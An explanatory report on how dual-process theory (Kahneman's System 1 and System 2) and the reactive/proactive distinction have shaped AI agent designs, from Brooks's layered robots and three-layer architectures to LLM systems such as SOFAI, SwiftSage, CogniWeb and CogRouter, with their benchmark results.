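# Proactive and reactive behaviour in AI agents, and dual-process theory as a design principle

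## What do reactive, proactive, System 1 and System 2 mean?

An AI agent is a program that observes an environment, such as a computer screen, a road or a calendar, and acts in it to reach a goal. The two main parts of many agents are a fast component that picks an action at once and a slow component that takes longer and works out a plan. Designers often call these parts System 1 and System 2, after the two kinds of human thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. System 1 thinking is fast and automatic, while System 2 thinking is slow and effortful. This distinction is older than the book, and psychologists call the family of theories built on it dual-process theory.

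Designers also describe agents as reactive or proactive. These terms are more confusing than Kahneman's, because "reactive" has at least three meanings in the literature and readers often have to guess which one a writer means.

### Kahneman's two systems

System 1 is thinking that runs quickly and automatically, with no feeling of having chosen it. System 2 is mental work that needs attention and fails when attention goes elsewhere. Kahneman gives an example of each in *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from the first chapter of his book. Most English speakers who hear "bread and..." use System 1 to finish the phrase before they can decide whether to. People also recognise 17 × 24 at once as a multiplication, and they can tell that 123 and 12,609 are implausible answers. But to find the right answer (408), they need System 2 to recall the method from school, go through its steps in order and hold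 the intermediate results in memory. The labels came from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West.

In *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, the published version of his Nobel lecture, Kahneman (2003) described System 1 as fast, automatic, effortless, associative and often emotionally charged, with habits that are hard to change. System 2 is slower, serial, effortful and deliberately controlled, but also more flexible and able to follow rules.

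Kahneman considered effort the most useful of these properties for telling the two systems apart. People have a limited capacity for mental effort, so two effortful tasks disrupt each other, while effortless ones can run together with little interference. Experimenters therefore give people two tasks at once and measure how performance suffers. A driver can hold a conversation on an empty highway, but should not try to calculate 17 × 24 while turning left into dense traffic. The contrast between parallel and serial processing is much the same, since easy operations can happen at the same time but hard ones must be done one after another.

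Fast thinking can be skilled. A chess master who walks past a game and announces mate in three is using System 1, and so is an experienced nurse who notices the early signs of heart failure. Long practice makes effortful skills effortless, so Kahneman treated the difference between the systems as a matter of degree. The weakness of fast thinking is that people do little to check what comes to mind. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but that would make the total $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. When the psychologist Shane Frederick gave the puzzle to students, 47 of 93 at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan got it wrong.

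On Kahneman's account, System 1 runs all the time and supplies impressions and impulses, which System 2 mostly accepts with little change. System 2 does more when System 1 has no answer, when something surprising happens, or when the person is about to make a mistake. The theory appeals to engineers because a process that takes little effort runs by default and a more demanding one steps in when needed. Kahneman called the two systems "useful fictions". He used sentences like "System 2 calculates products" as shorthand for facts about mental arithmetic, such as that it is voluntary and tiring. Psychologists dispute whether thought really divides in two, but this description is enough to understand what designers borrowed.

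### What an agent is

*Intelligent Agents*, a textbook chapter by Wooldridge, defines an agent as a computer system that sits in some environment and can act there without intervention from people or other systems to meet the objectives its designers gave it. This standard definition is broad enough to include a thermostat, which senses whether the room is too cold and switches the heating on or off, and a small program that monitors a mailbox and changes an icon when a message arrives.

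The thermostat is also what Wooldridge calls a purely reactive agent, and this has an exact meaning. Let $S$ be the set of states the environment can be in and $A$ the set of actions open to the agent. In the general case an agent is a function

$$\text{action}: S^* \to A$$

where $S^*$ is the set of sequences of states, so that the choice of action can depend on everything that has happened so far. A purely reactive agent is a function

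$$\text{action}: S \to A$$

and its choice depends on the present state alone. Any purely reactive agent can be rewritten in the general form, as a function that ignores all but the latest state. The reverse fails. A thermostat that waits for two cold readings in a row before it switches on the heating needs a memory of the previous reading, and no function from the present room temperature to an action can supply one.

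A good agent needs more than this. In a survey that later work on agents still builds on, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, listed four properties:

- autonomy, which means operating without direct intervention and with some control over its own actions
- social ability, which means interacting with other agents and possibly with people
- reactivity, which means perceiving the environment and responding in good time when it changes
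- pro-activeness, which means showing goal-directed behaviour "by taking the initiative"

An agent should be both reactive and proactive, and the difficulty is getting the proportion right. Wooldridge's chapter explains that an ordinary computer procedure already pursues a goal, in the sense that it produces a certain result if certain conditions hold when it starts. This works as long as nothing relevant changes while the procedure runs and the result stays worth having. In a changing environment, an agent that follows its procedure blindly will carry on after the plan has become hopeless, while an agent that responds to every change never stays with a goal long enough to reach it. Wooldridge compares the first to a manager who clings to a doomed project and the second to one who flits between projects and finishes none. Either kind of system is easy to build, but Wooldridge considered the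 problem of balancing the two "essentially still open".

Most of the agents discussed below choose their actions with a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. The model takes a description of a situation and continues it piece by piece, and the software around it can treat the resulting text as an answer, a plan or a command to carry out. A reasoning model is an LLM trained further to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Writing the extra text takes time and computing power, which makes a reasoning model a natural choice for an agent's slow component.

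### Three meanings of "reactive"

Wooldridge and Jennings use "reactive" as praise. Other writers usually use it to describe a limitation, but they disagree about which one. In a footnote to his doctoral thesis, *The Logical Modelling of Computational Multi-Agent Systems* (1992), Wooldridge already counted three uses of the word in computer science. One comes from the study of programs that run indefinitely and has little bearing on this subject. In the second, used by researchers in AI planning, a system is reactive if it can respond to changes in its environment. In the third, a reactive system responds directly to the world instead of reasoning explicitly about it.

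Being responsive and having no plan are separate properties, and an agent can have one without the other. A delivery robot that plans its whole route, and computes a new one within a second when a road closes, is responsive even though it plans. An agent that picks its actions from a simple lookup table has no plan, but it still responds too late if its computer is overloaded.

Writers who compare machines with Kahneman's systems tend to use "reactive" to mean acting without a plan. In *Metacognitive Agents for Ethical Decision Support*, Kennedy (2022) notes that computational models of the mind often make the same distinction as System 1 and System 2, but usually call the two kinds of processing reactive and deliberative. Reactive processing works on information that is already available, whereas deliberative processing can also involve reasoning about what is hidden and constructing hypothetical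 situations.

Recent work on AI assistants also uses "reactive" to describe an assistant that waits for its user to ask, regardless of how much it plans or how fast it responds. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026), a study of voice agents, contrasts proactive behaviour with acting only in response to a user's input. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) calls current language model agents "mostly reactive", and its examples include agents that repair faults in large codebases. Such an agent may spend an hour reading code, planning a repair and testing it, but it still counts as reactive in this sense because a developer had to formulate the task.

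The same machine can therefore be reactive in one sense and not in another. From here on, a *reactive agent* is one that picks each action from what it observes now, with little or no planning. This is looser than Wooldridge's formal definition, since it allows some memory. A *request-driven agent* acts only when a user asks, however much it plans afterwards. A *proactive agent* starts an action or makes an offer on its own initiative, to further a goal. This report uses no special term for the ability to respond to change in time. *Fast component* and *slow component* refer to parts of a machine, and System 1 and System 2 refer to human thinking, except where designers use those names for their own parts.

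### Speed and initiative

An agent that plans is not necessarily proactive. Wooldridge's example of goal-directed behaviour is a computer procedure, which has a goal but does nothing until something calls it. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of the field, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that planning in modern agents does not in itself transfer the initiative from the user to the system. Planning and proactivity are easy to confuse because the opposite of "reactive" is "deliberative" in one vocabulary and "proactive" in another. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) describes a line of work that treats proactivity as autonomous goal pursuit, in which the agent makes a plan, breaks it into steps and carries them out without continual prompting. The 1995 definition gives this reading some support, since it puts goal-directed behaviour and initiative into a single phrase.

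Whether an agent works fast or slowly is thus one question, and whether it waits for a request is another. All four combinations exist.

| | On request | Unasked |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Code completion: a programmer presses a key and the editor fills in the rest of the line. | Collision alarm: a car's software estimates that the driver has missed a hazard ahead and sounds a warning. |
| **Slow** | A hard question: a user poses a mathematical problem and a reasoning model works on it for several minutes. | A replanned trip: an airline cancels a flight, and an agent works out new connections and offers them before the traveller has asked. |

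An example can move between the reactive and proactive columns while the computation stays the same. If the editor displays its completion whenever the programmer pauses, without waiting for the key, the model does the same work in the same fraction of a second, but the programmer has not asked for help. If the traveller hears of the cancellation first and asks for new connections, the agent does as much planning as before, but it is now answering a request. An example can also change rows. If a quick model replaced the reasoning model, the answer would be faster and perhaps worse, but the user would still have to ask the question.

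Combining slow work with initiative is an old ambition. Wooldridge and Jennings opened their survey with an imagined digital assistant that tells its owner that a conference has accepted a paper, then looks into travel arrangements without being asked and returns with the cheapest and most convenient options. An agent can also deliberately delay work that nobody requested. In an example from *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), an agent finds at nine in the evening that a research project lacks some experiments and a summary. The user is busy and the main experiments need the computer's processors, so the agent waits until the user is asleep to do the extra work.

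The collision alarm is the hardest of the four to classify. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* defines proactivity as anticipatory behaviour that addresses a user's needs, opportunities or problems without an explicit request, and almost any alarm seems to meet that definition. Tang and colleagues also require the system to introduce something that its instructions do not already settle, such as the moment to act or a new subgoal. It must have a real alternative, which may be silence. It must choose on the basis of beliefs about the user's aims, the environment and the consequences, and its objective must include a benefit that the user shares or would endorse. A timer set by the user goes off without a further request, but it fails this test because the rule fixed everything beforehand. An alarm that sounds whenever the gap to the next car falls below ten metres also fails, and is more like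 the thermostat. The alarm in the table passes because its software has to estimate what the driver has noticed, and can stay silent.

Kahneman's account gives no reason to associate slow thinking with initiative either. System 1 continually produces impressions without being prompted, while System 2 often starts because System 1 has run into difficulty.

A proactive agent has to decide whether to intervene and, if so, what to do, and either decision can be fast or slow. With the cancelled flight, a simple check of the airline's messages might be enough to start a long search for connections. An agent that helps a surgeon might instead need to assess carefully whether this is a good moment to interrupt, and then give a two-word reminder. A *gate* is a rule that determines whether an agent intervenes, or whether a fast component calls on a slow one.

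## How did Kahneman's two systems become a design for AI agents?

By the early 1990s, roboticists were building agents with a fast component, a slow component and a gate between them. They settled on this design because planning every action made robots too slow, but robots without any planning could do too little. Kahneman's terms became common in AI much later, mostly through researchers who worked on neural networks. By then, many fast components were neural networks that learned from examples, which a slow component could supply.

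### Robots that planned first

Three well-known early mobile robots, Shakey at the Stanford Research Institute, the Stanford Cart, and Hilare in Toulouse, each sensed their surroundings, built a model of them, planned a path through the model and then followed the path. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, called them excruciatingly slow, even though their builders used the most powerful computers available and prepared the rooms to suit the robots. The Cart rolled forward a metre, stopped, took pictures, computed for a long time and rolled forward again. Moravec (1981), in *Rover Visual Obstacle Avoidance*, reported that it completed several 20-metre courses in about five hours each.

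Brooks noted that these robots spent much of their computing time on perception and on building the model, and relatively little on planning and acting, so a faster planner would not have helped much. The delay also left the robots badly suited to a changing world. The Cart lost track of its position when the shadows moved with the sun.

Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, described two ways such a robot fails. The world can change while the robot is planning, so the plan is out of date by the time it is ready. Or a step can have an unexpected result, and the robot carries out the remaining steps even though they no longer fit the situation. Gat called this "running researcher syndrome", because somebody has to chase the robot and press the emergency stop. In both cases the robot relies on stored information that no longer matches the world.

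### Brooks's layers

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, responded by removing the central model. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986), he divided the control program into layers by behaviour. The lowest layer keeps the robot from touching anything, the second makes it wander, and the third makes it explore by heading for distant places that look reachable. Brooks listed five further layers, including building maps and making plans, but had so far built only the first two and part of the third.

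Each layer consists of small modules that pass messages along fixed wires, with no shared memory and no central controller. A higher layer can take over by *suppressing* a message on its way into a lower module and substituting its own, or by *inhibiting* a module's output, so that anything the module sends during a set period is lost. The lower layer keeps running throughout, so if the higher layer produces nothing in time, the lower layer's commands go through and the robot still behaves sensibly.

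The lowest layer treats every point the sonar detects as a repelling force that weakens with the square of the distance. It adds these forces together and moves the robot if the total is large enough. The wandering layer picks a new heading about every ten seconds, combines it with the same forces, and replaces the lower layer's command with the result. The robot then travels roughly along its heading but swerves around obstacles.

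With only the lowest layer running, Brooks's robot found an open space and stayed there until something approached, and two people could herd it through a doorway. With the exploring layer added, it headed for the most distant point in the room and went around anyone who stepped in front of it. Sometimes a sonar error put the goal behind a wall, and the robot stopped where the pull of the goal roughly balanced the push of the wall. A separate module detected when the robot had been idle for a few seconds and started a search for a new route. This module was a primitive gate because it used a simple check to start a heavier computation when the quick behaviour got stuck.

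These robots were fast, but they struggled with longer tasks. The most ambitious, Herbert, was programmed to fetch soda cans from offices, but Gat knew of no record that it ever completed a retrieval flawlessly. Gat also quoted Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who had tried Brooks's method. They found that higher layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so a small change at the bottom could force a redesign of the whole controller. Sometimes, too, the lower layer should have overruled the higher one. The lack of memory also caused problems. A smooth wall can reflect sonar away from the sensor and go undetected, and a robot that keeps no record of the wall may drive into it.

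Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, made the more general objection that taking advice, preparing for an event and imagining the outcome of an action all require concepts, which let an agent consider situations other than the present one. Kirsh accepted that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning. People can even finish a jigsaw puzzle mostly by looking, if the shapes of the pieces leave few choices. But Kirsh denied that conceptual thought has to be slow, since a speaker chooses among dozens of words in a few hundred milliseconds. This is a problem for any design that assumes fast behaviour involves no thinking, and the later two-part designs mostly don't address it.

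### Putting a planner on top

Two small robots, Tooth and Rocky III, showed around 1990 that layers work better when the higher ones advise the lower ones instead of overriding them. They picked up small objects and carried them back to a beacon, and ran dozens of trials without failing. However, nobody could give them a different task without rewriting their program. At least three groups, working more or less independently, then reached nearly the same solution, a robot with three components. In Gat's version they are:

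- a *controller*, which connects sensors closely to motors and runs simple behaviours such as following a wall
- a *sequencer*, which chooses the behaviour to run next and keeps track of what has happened so far
- a *deliberator*, which does the time-consuming work, such as searching for a plan

Gat explained the division by what each component stores. The controller stores almost nothing, the sequencer stores memories of the past, and the deliberator produces predictions about the future. "Fast" and "slow" are relative to how quickly the environment changes, so the controller could contain a planner if the environment changed slowly enough.

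The deliberator runs as a separate process, and the robot may switch behaviours several times before it returns an answer. Designers differed over which component should be in charge. In the 3T architecture, the deliberator produces plans for the sequencer to carry out, whereas in Gat's own ATLANTIS, the sequencer queries the deliberator as needed.

Gat's example was Alfred, a cylindrical robot a foot wide that competed in a 1993 contest. In one event it had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. Alfred had an accurate map but no information about its starting position, and it worked out where it was as follows:

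1. The controller turned the robot towards the nearest object and drove up to it.
2. The sequencer checked that the object was a wall by trying to follow it for two metres. It then kept the robot following the wall and recorded each turn.
3. After every turn, the deliberator compared the recorded sequence with the wall shapes on the map. Once only one place matched, Alfred had its position.
4. The deliberator planned paths to the places where the coffeepot might be, and the sequencer carried them out by switching the controller from one behaviour to another.

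Throughout, the controller slowed the robot near obstacles and stopped it before a collision without input from the other components. Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, although someone had to tell it when the coffeepot was near because it had no sensor that could detect one. It planned by exhaustive search, which was feasible because the maze was small. Gat considered this a strength of the design because, with a good sequencer, even a trivial planner can control a robot on a complex task.

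Alfred's controller also left some decisions to the sequencer. It steered around obstacles on the left or right, but it did not turn when one was directly ahead, because it had no information that favoured either side. This is an early case of *deferral*, in which a fast component passes a decision to a slower one.

*TouringMachines* (Ferguson, 1992) arranged the layers differently. In these simulated vehicles, a reactive layer handles sudden events, a planning layer plans routes, and a modelling layer predicts what other vehicles will do and looks for conflicts. All three receive sensor data and propose actions at the same time. The vehicle can carry out only one action per cycle, so Ferguson wrote rules to handle competing proposals. *Censor* rules remove information before it reaches a layer, and *suppressor* rules remove proposed actions before they reach the motors.

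When the plan is to overtake, for instance, a suppressor rule discards the reactive layer's command to steer away from the lane marking. But the reactive layer can override a plan to wait at a red light, and the agent drives through if another vehicle is about to hit the agent from behind. No layer has permanent priority, and the designer has to anticipate the conflicts and write the rules by hand.

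The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman was more interested in understanding minds than in driving robots. *Damasio, Descartes, Alarms and Meta-management* (Sloman, 1998) combined reactive and deliberative mechanisms with "meta-management", which monitors and redirects the agent's own processing. His design for a human-like mind, H-CogAff, also has alarms that are always on. *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Sloman, 2008) explained that an alarm has to recognise patterns quickly instead of reasoning, to make the agent freeze or flee in time. A crude alarm will sometimes go off for no reason or miss a danger, so meta-management can raise or lower the threshold at which alarms interrupt other work.

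Brooks doubted that hybrids solved the underlying problem. He thought the reactive part improved performance a little, but the reasoning part would run into the same limits somewhat later.

Researchers did not need Kahneman's terms to design these systems. Gat wrote that the guidelines for three-layer robots came from observing which algorithms worked, not from any fundamental theory. Sloman studied human thought but used the older terms "reactive" and "deliberative".

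### How Kahneman's terms arrived

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) made the comparison more specific. It introduced Expert Iteration, a method for playing board games that combines a neural network with tree search. Tree search examines possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. It can find strong moves but takes time at every turn. A network can produce a move almost at once, but only after it has learned from good examples.

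In Expert Iteration the search supplies the examples. Suppose the search has examined a position $s$ a total of $n(s)$ times and tried move $a$ on $n(s,a)$ of them. In one version of the method, the network learns to give each move a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ that minimises

$$L = -\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

This quantity is smallest when the network's probabilities match the share of the search spent on each move. The search returns most often to moves that turn out well, so the network learns to pick them out without searching. The improved network then guides the next round of search by giving a bonus to the moves it rates highly. That search spends less time on poor moves, finds better ones, and provides better examples for the next network. The researchers tested this on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Their final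 program beat MoHex 1.0, an earlier computer champion, without learning from human games.

This resembles the way a chess master's effortful analysis becomes quick recognition after years of practice. Alfred had no such process, because programmers wrote its fast behaviours by hand and its planner never improved them. But the advance came from deep learning and search and did not depend on the psychological comparison. In the same year, Google's DeepMind used a closely related loop in AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, and described it in the ordinary terms of search and reinforcement learning.

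Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, brought the terms to a much larger audience in a 2019 talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning". He used System 1 for what neural networks already did well, such as perception and quick judgement, and System 2 for the step-by-step reasoning they lacked. He wanted networks to acquire these abilities themselves, rather than have a conventional planner attached to them. *From Machine Learning to Robotics* (Roy, Posner and colleagues, 2021), which Bengio co-wrote, outlines one hypothesis behind this work, that conscious thought passes through a bottleneck and that a machine with a similar limit might be better at learning the kind of simple causal relationships that people describe in words.

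Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2021) proposed a broader research programme in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, a position paper first circulated in 2020. They argued that researchers should look for the causes of human abilities that AI still lacked, such as adaptability and common sense, and try to build those causes into machines. The paper contained research questions but no finished agent. Members of the group later developed SOFAI, a system that chooses between fast and slow solvers.

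From 2023 the terms spread to agents built on LLMs. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared a language model's ordinary word-by-word output to System 1 and added a search over partial solutions as a counterpart to System 2. SwiftSage, an agent from the same year, paired a small, quick model with a larger one that planned. LLMs made the slow component much easier to build, since a model can write a plan from a task description in ordinary language, while Alfred's programmer had to supply a map in a special format. With later reasoning models, one network could serve as both systems, either answering at once or writing out its steps first.

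### New names and new problems

Much of this was a renaming of existing methods. Roy and colleagues wrote that AI researchers had spent decades developing "System 2 equivalents", including symbolic reasoning, traditional planning and even brute-force search. By that standard, Alfred's search of the maze was a System 2 process. They also listed as an open question whether System 1 and System 2 components should run in parallel or whether one should start only on demand. Roboticists had already tried both, with Ferguson's layers running in parallel and Gat's sequencer calling the planner on demand.

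Learning introduced a new and harder problem, because a learned network does not come with a test for its own failure. A programmer who writes a behaviour by hand can also write such a test. Alfred, for example, stopped if it had travelled more than two metres without a valid reading of the wall it was following. Gat made this a general rule, asking for algorithms that "never fail to detect a failure". Roy and colleagues noted that learned models are often overconfident in situations unlike their training. They drew on psychology for more than a pair of labels, suggesting that engineers look to metacognition, the human ability to judge one's own knowledge, for a way to decide when a quick answer is good enough.

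The two-system vocabulary also has no name for the sequencer, which keeps track of a routine activity without searching for a plan, even though Gat credited the sequencer with much of Alfred's success. It can also make slowness seem like a fixed property of a component, when for Gat it depended on the surroundings. A planner that needs ten seconds is too slow to steer a car through traffic, but fast enough to rebook a cancelled flight.

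## How does an agent choose between quick and slow solving when the world waits?

A text adventure or a planning puzzle does not change while an agent thinks. The slow component can take ten seconds or ten minutes and its plan will still fit the situation, so the agent avoids the problem the early robots had. But slow solving still takes time and computing power, and usually costs money, while a quick answer is often just as good. The agent therefore needs a way to choose between them. Some designers write a separate gate for this, using a calculation or a list of warning signs. Many newer models have no separate gate and learn in training how much to think at each step.

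### SOFAI: weighing benefit against cost

SOFAI, short for Slow and Fast AI, is a general design by researchers at IBM and several universities. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, describe its parts:

- *fast solvers*, which answer from past experience without reasoning about the new problem
- *slow solvers*, which search for an answer or reason in several steps
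- *models* of the world, of other agents and of the system itself, the last of which records every past decision, the solver that made it and how well it turned out
- a *metacognitive module*, which serves as the gate

SOFAI sends every problem to a fast solver first, even when the problem obviously needs a slow one. The fast solver returns an answer and a confidence level, and the metacognitive module then either accepts the answer or calls a slow solver.

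The researchers tested the design on a navigation task in which the agent has to cross a grid to a goal whose location it does not know. The agent loses 4 points for each move, gains 10 for reaching the goal, and loses 50 for entering a penalised cell or making a penalised kind of move. It has no list of these penalties, and one move in ten can take it to a cell it did not choose.

The fast solver looks up what happened after earlier moves from the same cell and picks the move with the highest expected reward. In a cell with no history, it moves at random. The slow solver gives each possible move two scores, one for avoiding penalties and one for reaching the goal quickly. It switches back and forth between the scores, adding up each move's advantage over the others, and picks the first move whose total reaches a threshold. Both scores come from a separate round of learning beforehand, which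 gives the slow solver an initial advantage.

Once the fast solver has proposed a move, the gate works as follows:

1. It sets its trust in the fast solver to the lower of two numbers, the solver's confidence and the share of its past moves that broke no rule.
2. If trust exceeds a preset level of risk aversion, and the route so far is going about as well as earlier routes did by the same cell, the gate accepts the move.
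3. Otherwise it estimates the cost of slow solving, which is the time the slow solver usually takes, $T_{\text{slow}}$, divided by the time left, $T_{\text{left}}$. If this exceeds 1 there is too little time, and the gate accepts the fast move after all.
4. If there is enough time, it calls the slow solver when

$$R_{\text{slow}} - R_{\text{fast}} \ge \frac{T_{\text{slow}}}{T_{\text{left}}} - r$$

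Here $R_{\text{slow}}$ and $R_{\text{fast}}$ are the gate's estimates of the two solvers' rewards, scaled to be comparable with the cost. Occasionally the gate picks a solver at random instead, so that it keeps collecting data on both.

The correction $r$ comes from a step called reflection. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, an article on the same system, explains that after every 25 routes SOFAI takes the latest fifth of its stored routes and simulates how they would have gone with the slow solver alone. If the simulated routes are better than the stored ones, $r$ goes up and the gate calls the slow solver more readily.

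The main experiment covered 500 routes on each of ten random grids, with five versions of the fast solver that differed in how often they moved at random. SOFAI did best with a version that did so a quarter of the time:

| | Time per route (ms) | Average reward | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | 1.3 | −453 | 12.2 |
| Slow solver alone | 235.8 | −208 | 11.5 |
| SOFAI | 69.6 | −122 | 9.4 |

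SOFAI found better routes than the slow solver alone and took less than a third as long. When its fast solver moved at random, SOFAI still did about as well as the slow solver alone, so the gate protected it well against a useless fast solver.

SOFAI's time saving is more reliable than its gain in quality. The average reward of −122 matches the result at the highest risk aversion, where SOFAI broke 0.94 rules per route. At the lowest setting, it broke 1.75 and its average reward fell to −201, close to the slow solver's. In further runs, also with four penalised moves, the slow solver alone averaged −158 and SOFAI −196, although SOFAI took about a third of the time. With three penalised moves, the slow solver averaged −40 and SOFAI −94. SOFAI was faster than the slow solver in all these comparisons unless its fast solver was completely random.

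SOFAI also came to use its fast solver more, unless that solver was fully random. With a fast solver that never moved at random, the two solvers' shares of the moves swung back and forth for about 150 routes, after which the fast solver made most of them. The quarter-random version made most of the moves almost from the start, because a little randomness kept it from going round in loops. With the fully random version, SOFAI kept relying on the slow solver, and did so even more after about 250 routes.

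Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues compare this shift to the way people learn skills such as driving, but the mechanism is simple. The fast solver draws on a growing record of past moves, including the slow solver's, which it can repeat without being retrained. SOFAI's record helps only in cells the agent has already visited, whereas the neural network in Expert Iteration can apply what it learned from search to new positions.

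A second experiment used planning problems, such as stacking blocks in a given order. The fast solver was Plansformer, a language model trained to write plans, and the slow solvers were two conventional planning programs. Each solver had 60 seconds. The gate could be much simpler here, because a program can simulate a plan and check whether it reaches every goal. SOFAI called the slow planner if Plansformer's plan failed and similar problems suggested that the planner would finish in time.

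On 100 problems from each of six domains, Plansformer alone produced a correct plan 71% of the time, and the planner FastDownward alone did so 76% of the time. SOFAI, which uses both, reached 84%. It gained most in the two hardest domains, where FastDownward often ran out of time. In the four easier domains, FastDownward solved every problem in about a tenth of a second, and running Plansformer first increased the time to about two seconds.

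The other planner, LPG, is the "slow" solver, but it solved every problem in an average of 0.66 seconds, while the "fast" solver, Plansformer, took 2.21. Trying Plansformer before LPG did raise the share of plans that were as short as possible, from 46% with LPG alone to 76%. SOFAI labels solvers by whether they rely on experience or reasoning, so a designer who uses the labels to judge speed may put the solvers in the wrong order.

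These versions of SOFAI choose between two solvers that work separately. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025) uses an ordinary LLM as the fast solver and a reasoning model as the slow one, and lets solvers collaborate over several rounds.

### SwiftSage and CogniWeb: watching for trouble

*SWIFTSAGE* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that calls its slow component when it detects signs of trouble, without estimating the benefits or drawbacks of doing so. The agent works in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated rooms described in text, where it carries out school science tasks such as boiling a liquid or testing whether a substance conducts electricity. The simulator gives a score from 0 to 100, with credit for intermediate steps. Nothing happens in the simulation between actions.

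The fast component, Swift, is a small language model with 770 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It learned by imitating a scripted agent that comes with ScienceWorld and can solve the tasks, using about 62,000 examples of what that agent did next. Swift's input includes the last ten actions and their results, the current room and the objects the agent is carrying. Swift usually starts a task well, but its examples contained only correct actions, so it learned little about recovering from mistakes. If the stove is broken, for example, Swift may keep trying to switch it on.

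The slow component, Sage, sends two prompts to a large model, GPT-4 in the main experiment. The first contains questions about which objects the task requires, which subgoal comes next and whether any mistake needs fixing. In response to the second, the model turns the next subgoal into a list of actions, typically about five. The agent then works through the list without calling the large model again.

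Swift begins every task. Sage takes over under any of four conditions:

- *Stuck*: five steps in a row have earned no reward.
- *Invalid*: Swift proposes an action that is impossible in the current situation.
- *Critical*: Swift proposes a decisive action, such as giving the final answer, where one mistake can end the task.
- *Unexpected*: the simulator's reply signals a problem, with a phrase such as "No known action can match".

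Control returns to Swift when the list runs out or two actions in a row fail. The "critical" rule takes effect before any harm occurs, but the "stuck" rule can take effect only after five wasted steps. Those wasted steps are acceptable in a simulator, but less so for an agent that sends emails or handles chemicals.

Lin and colleagues compared SwiftSage with three agents that call GPT-4 for every action. SayCan ranks the model's suggestions by feasibility, ReAct has the model write down subgoals as it works, and Reflexion lets it retry a failed task up to three times with notes on what went wrong. They tested the agents on 270 variations of 30 types of task and measured their use of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write.

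| Agent | Average score | GPT-4 tokens per action |
|---|---|---|
| SwiftSage | 84.7 | 757 |
| Swift alone | 49.2 | 0 |
| Reflexion | 45.3 | 2,983 |
| ReAct | 36.4 | 1,971 |
| SayCan | 33.8 | 1,856 |

These results date from 2023, and newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4. They are also weaker evidence about switching than they seem, because Swift alone beat all three GPT-4 agents. It probably did so because it had trained on thousands of ScienceWorld actions, while the GPT-4 agents saw complete solutions to only one or two similar tasks. The fairer comparison is between SwiftSage and Swift alone, where adding the slow component raised the score by 35 points.

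Sage's contribution depended on the quality of its large model. With GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, SwiftSage's score fell to 62.2. On short tasks it scored 72.8, compared with 78.7 for Swift alone, so calling Sage lowered the score. The four triggers could not prevent this because they detect problems with Swift, not whether Sage would do better.

CogniWeb applies a similar design to websites. In *Cognitive Duality for Adaptive Web Agents*, Liu, Zhang and Hu (2025) used a small trained model to click through familiar pages. The slow component, for harder steps, was GPT-4o prompted to reason about the last ten actions. A language model helps decide when to switch, using examples such as filling in a map's search box. Fixed rules also call the slow component when an action has failed three times in a row or the agent has reached an invalid state.

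On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites, CogniWeb succeeded 44.0% of the time and used 394 tokens per task. The slow component alone succeeded 46.1% of the time with 1,504 tokens per task, so switching cut the token count by 74% and lowered the success rate by about two percentage points. GPT-4o without reasoning, used alone as a fast component, succeeded 15.6% of the time.

Most of that last gap came from feedback on earlier attempts rather than from slow thinking. After each task, CogniWeb's slow component uses the benchmark's score for that attempt to write a summary of what it learned, which it keeps for later tasks. Without these summaries, the slow component alone succeeded on 22.4% of tasks. An ordinary website would not provide this feedback.

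### CogRouter: one model with four depths

A single language model can also do both the quick and the slow solving. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Think Fast and Slow*, trained one to choose among four levels of reasoning at each step. At level 1 it just acts. Level 2 adds a description of the situation and the available actions, and level 3 adds the goal and a review of what has happened so far. At level 4 the model also imagines the consequences of several possible actions. At each step it writes the number of the level, then the matching amount of reasoning, then the action, so the gate is part of its own output.

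This behaviour is hard to train because reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever a model did in successful attempts, usually gives every step of an attempt the same credit. Deep thinking tends to go with success, so the model learns to think deeply at every step. When Yang and colleagues trained a model with GRPO, a standard method, it used level 4 for 77% of its steps on household tasks, even though it had started with a balanced mix of levels.

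Their own system, CogRouter, starts from successful attempts by GPT-4o. For each step the researchers picked a level at random and had GPT-4o write the reasoning that would fit it, so the model got equal practice at all four. Reinforcement learning follows, with a change in how it assigns credit. For every step of a successful attempt, the model writes new reasoning at each level $k$ while the action stays the same. The method then measures how confidently the model predicts that action:

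$$C_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_n \mid h, k, t_k, a_{<n})$$

Here $a_1, \dots, a_N$ are the tokens of the action, $h$ is the history of the task, $t_k$ is the reasoning at level $k$, and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to each token. Levels with higher confidence get a larger share of the credit. If the model is no more confident in opening a door with level 4 reasoning than with level 1, level 4 gets no extra credit.

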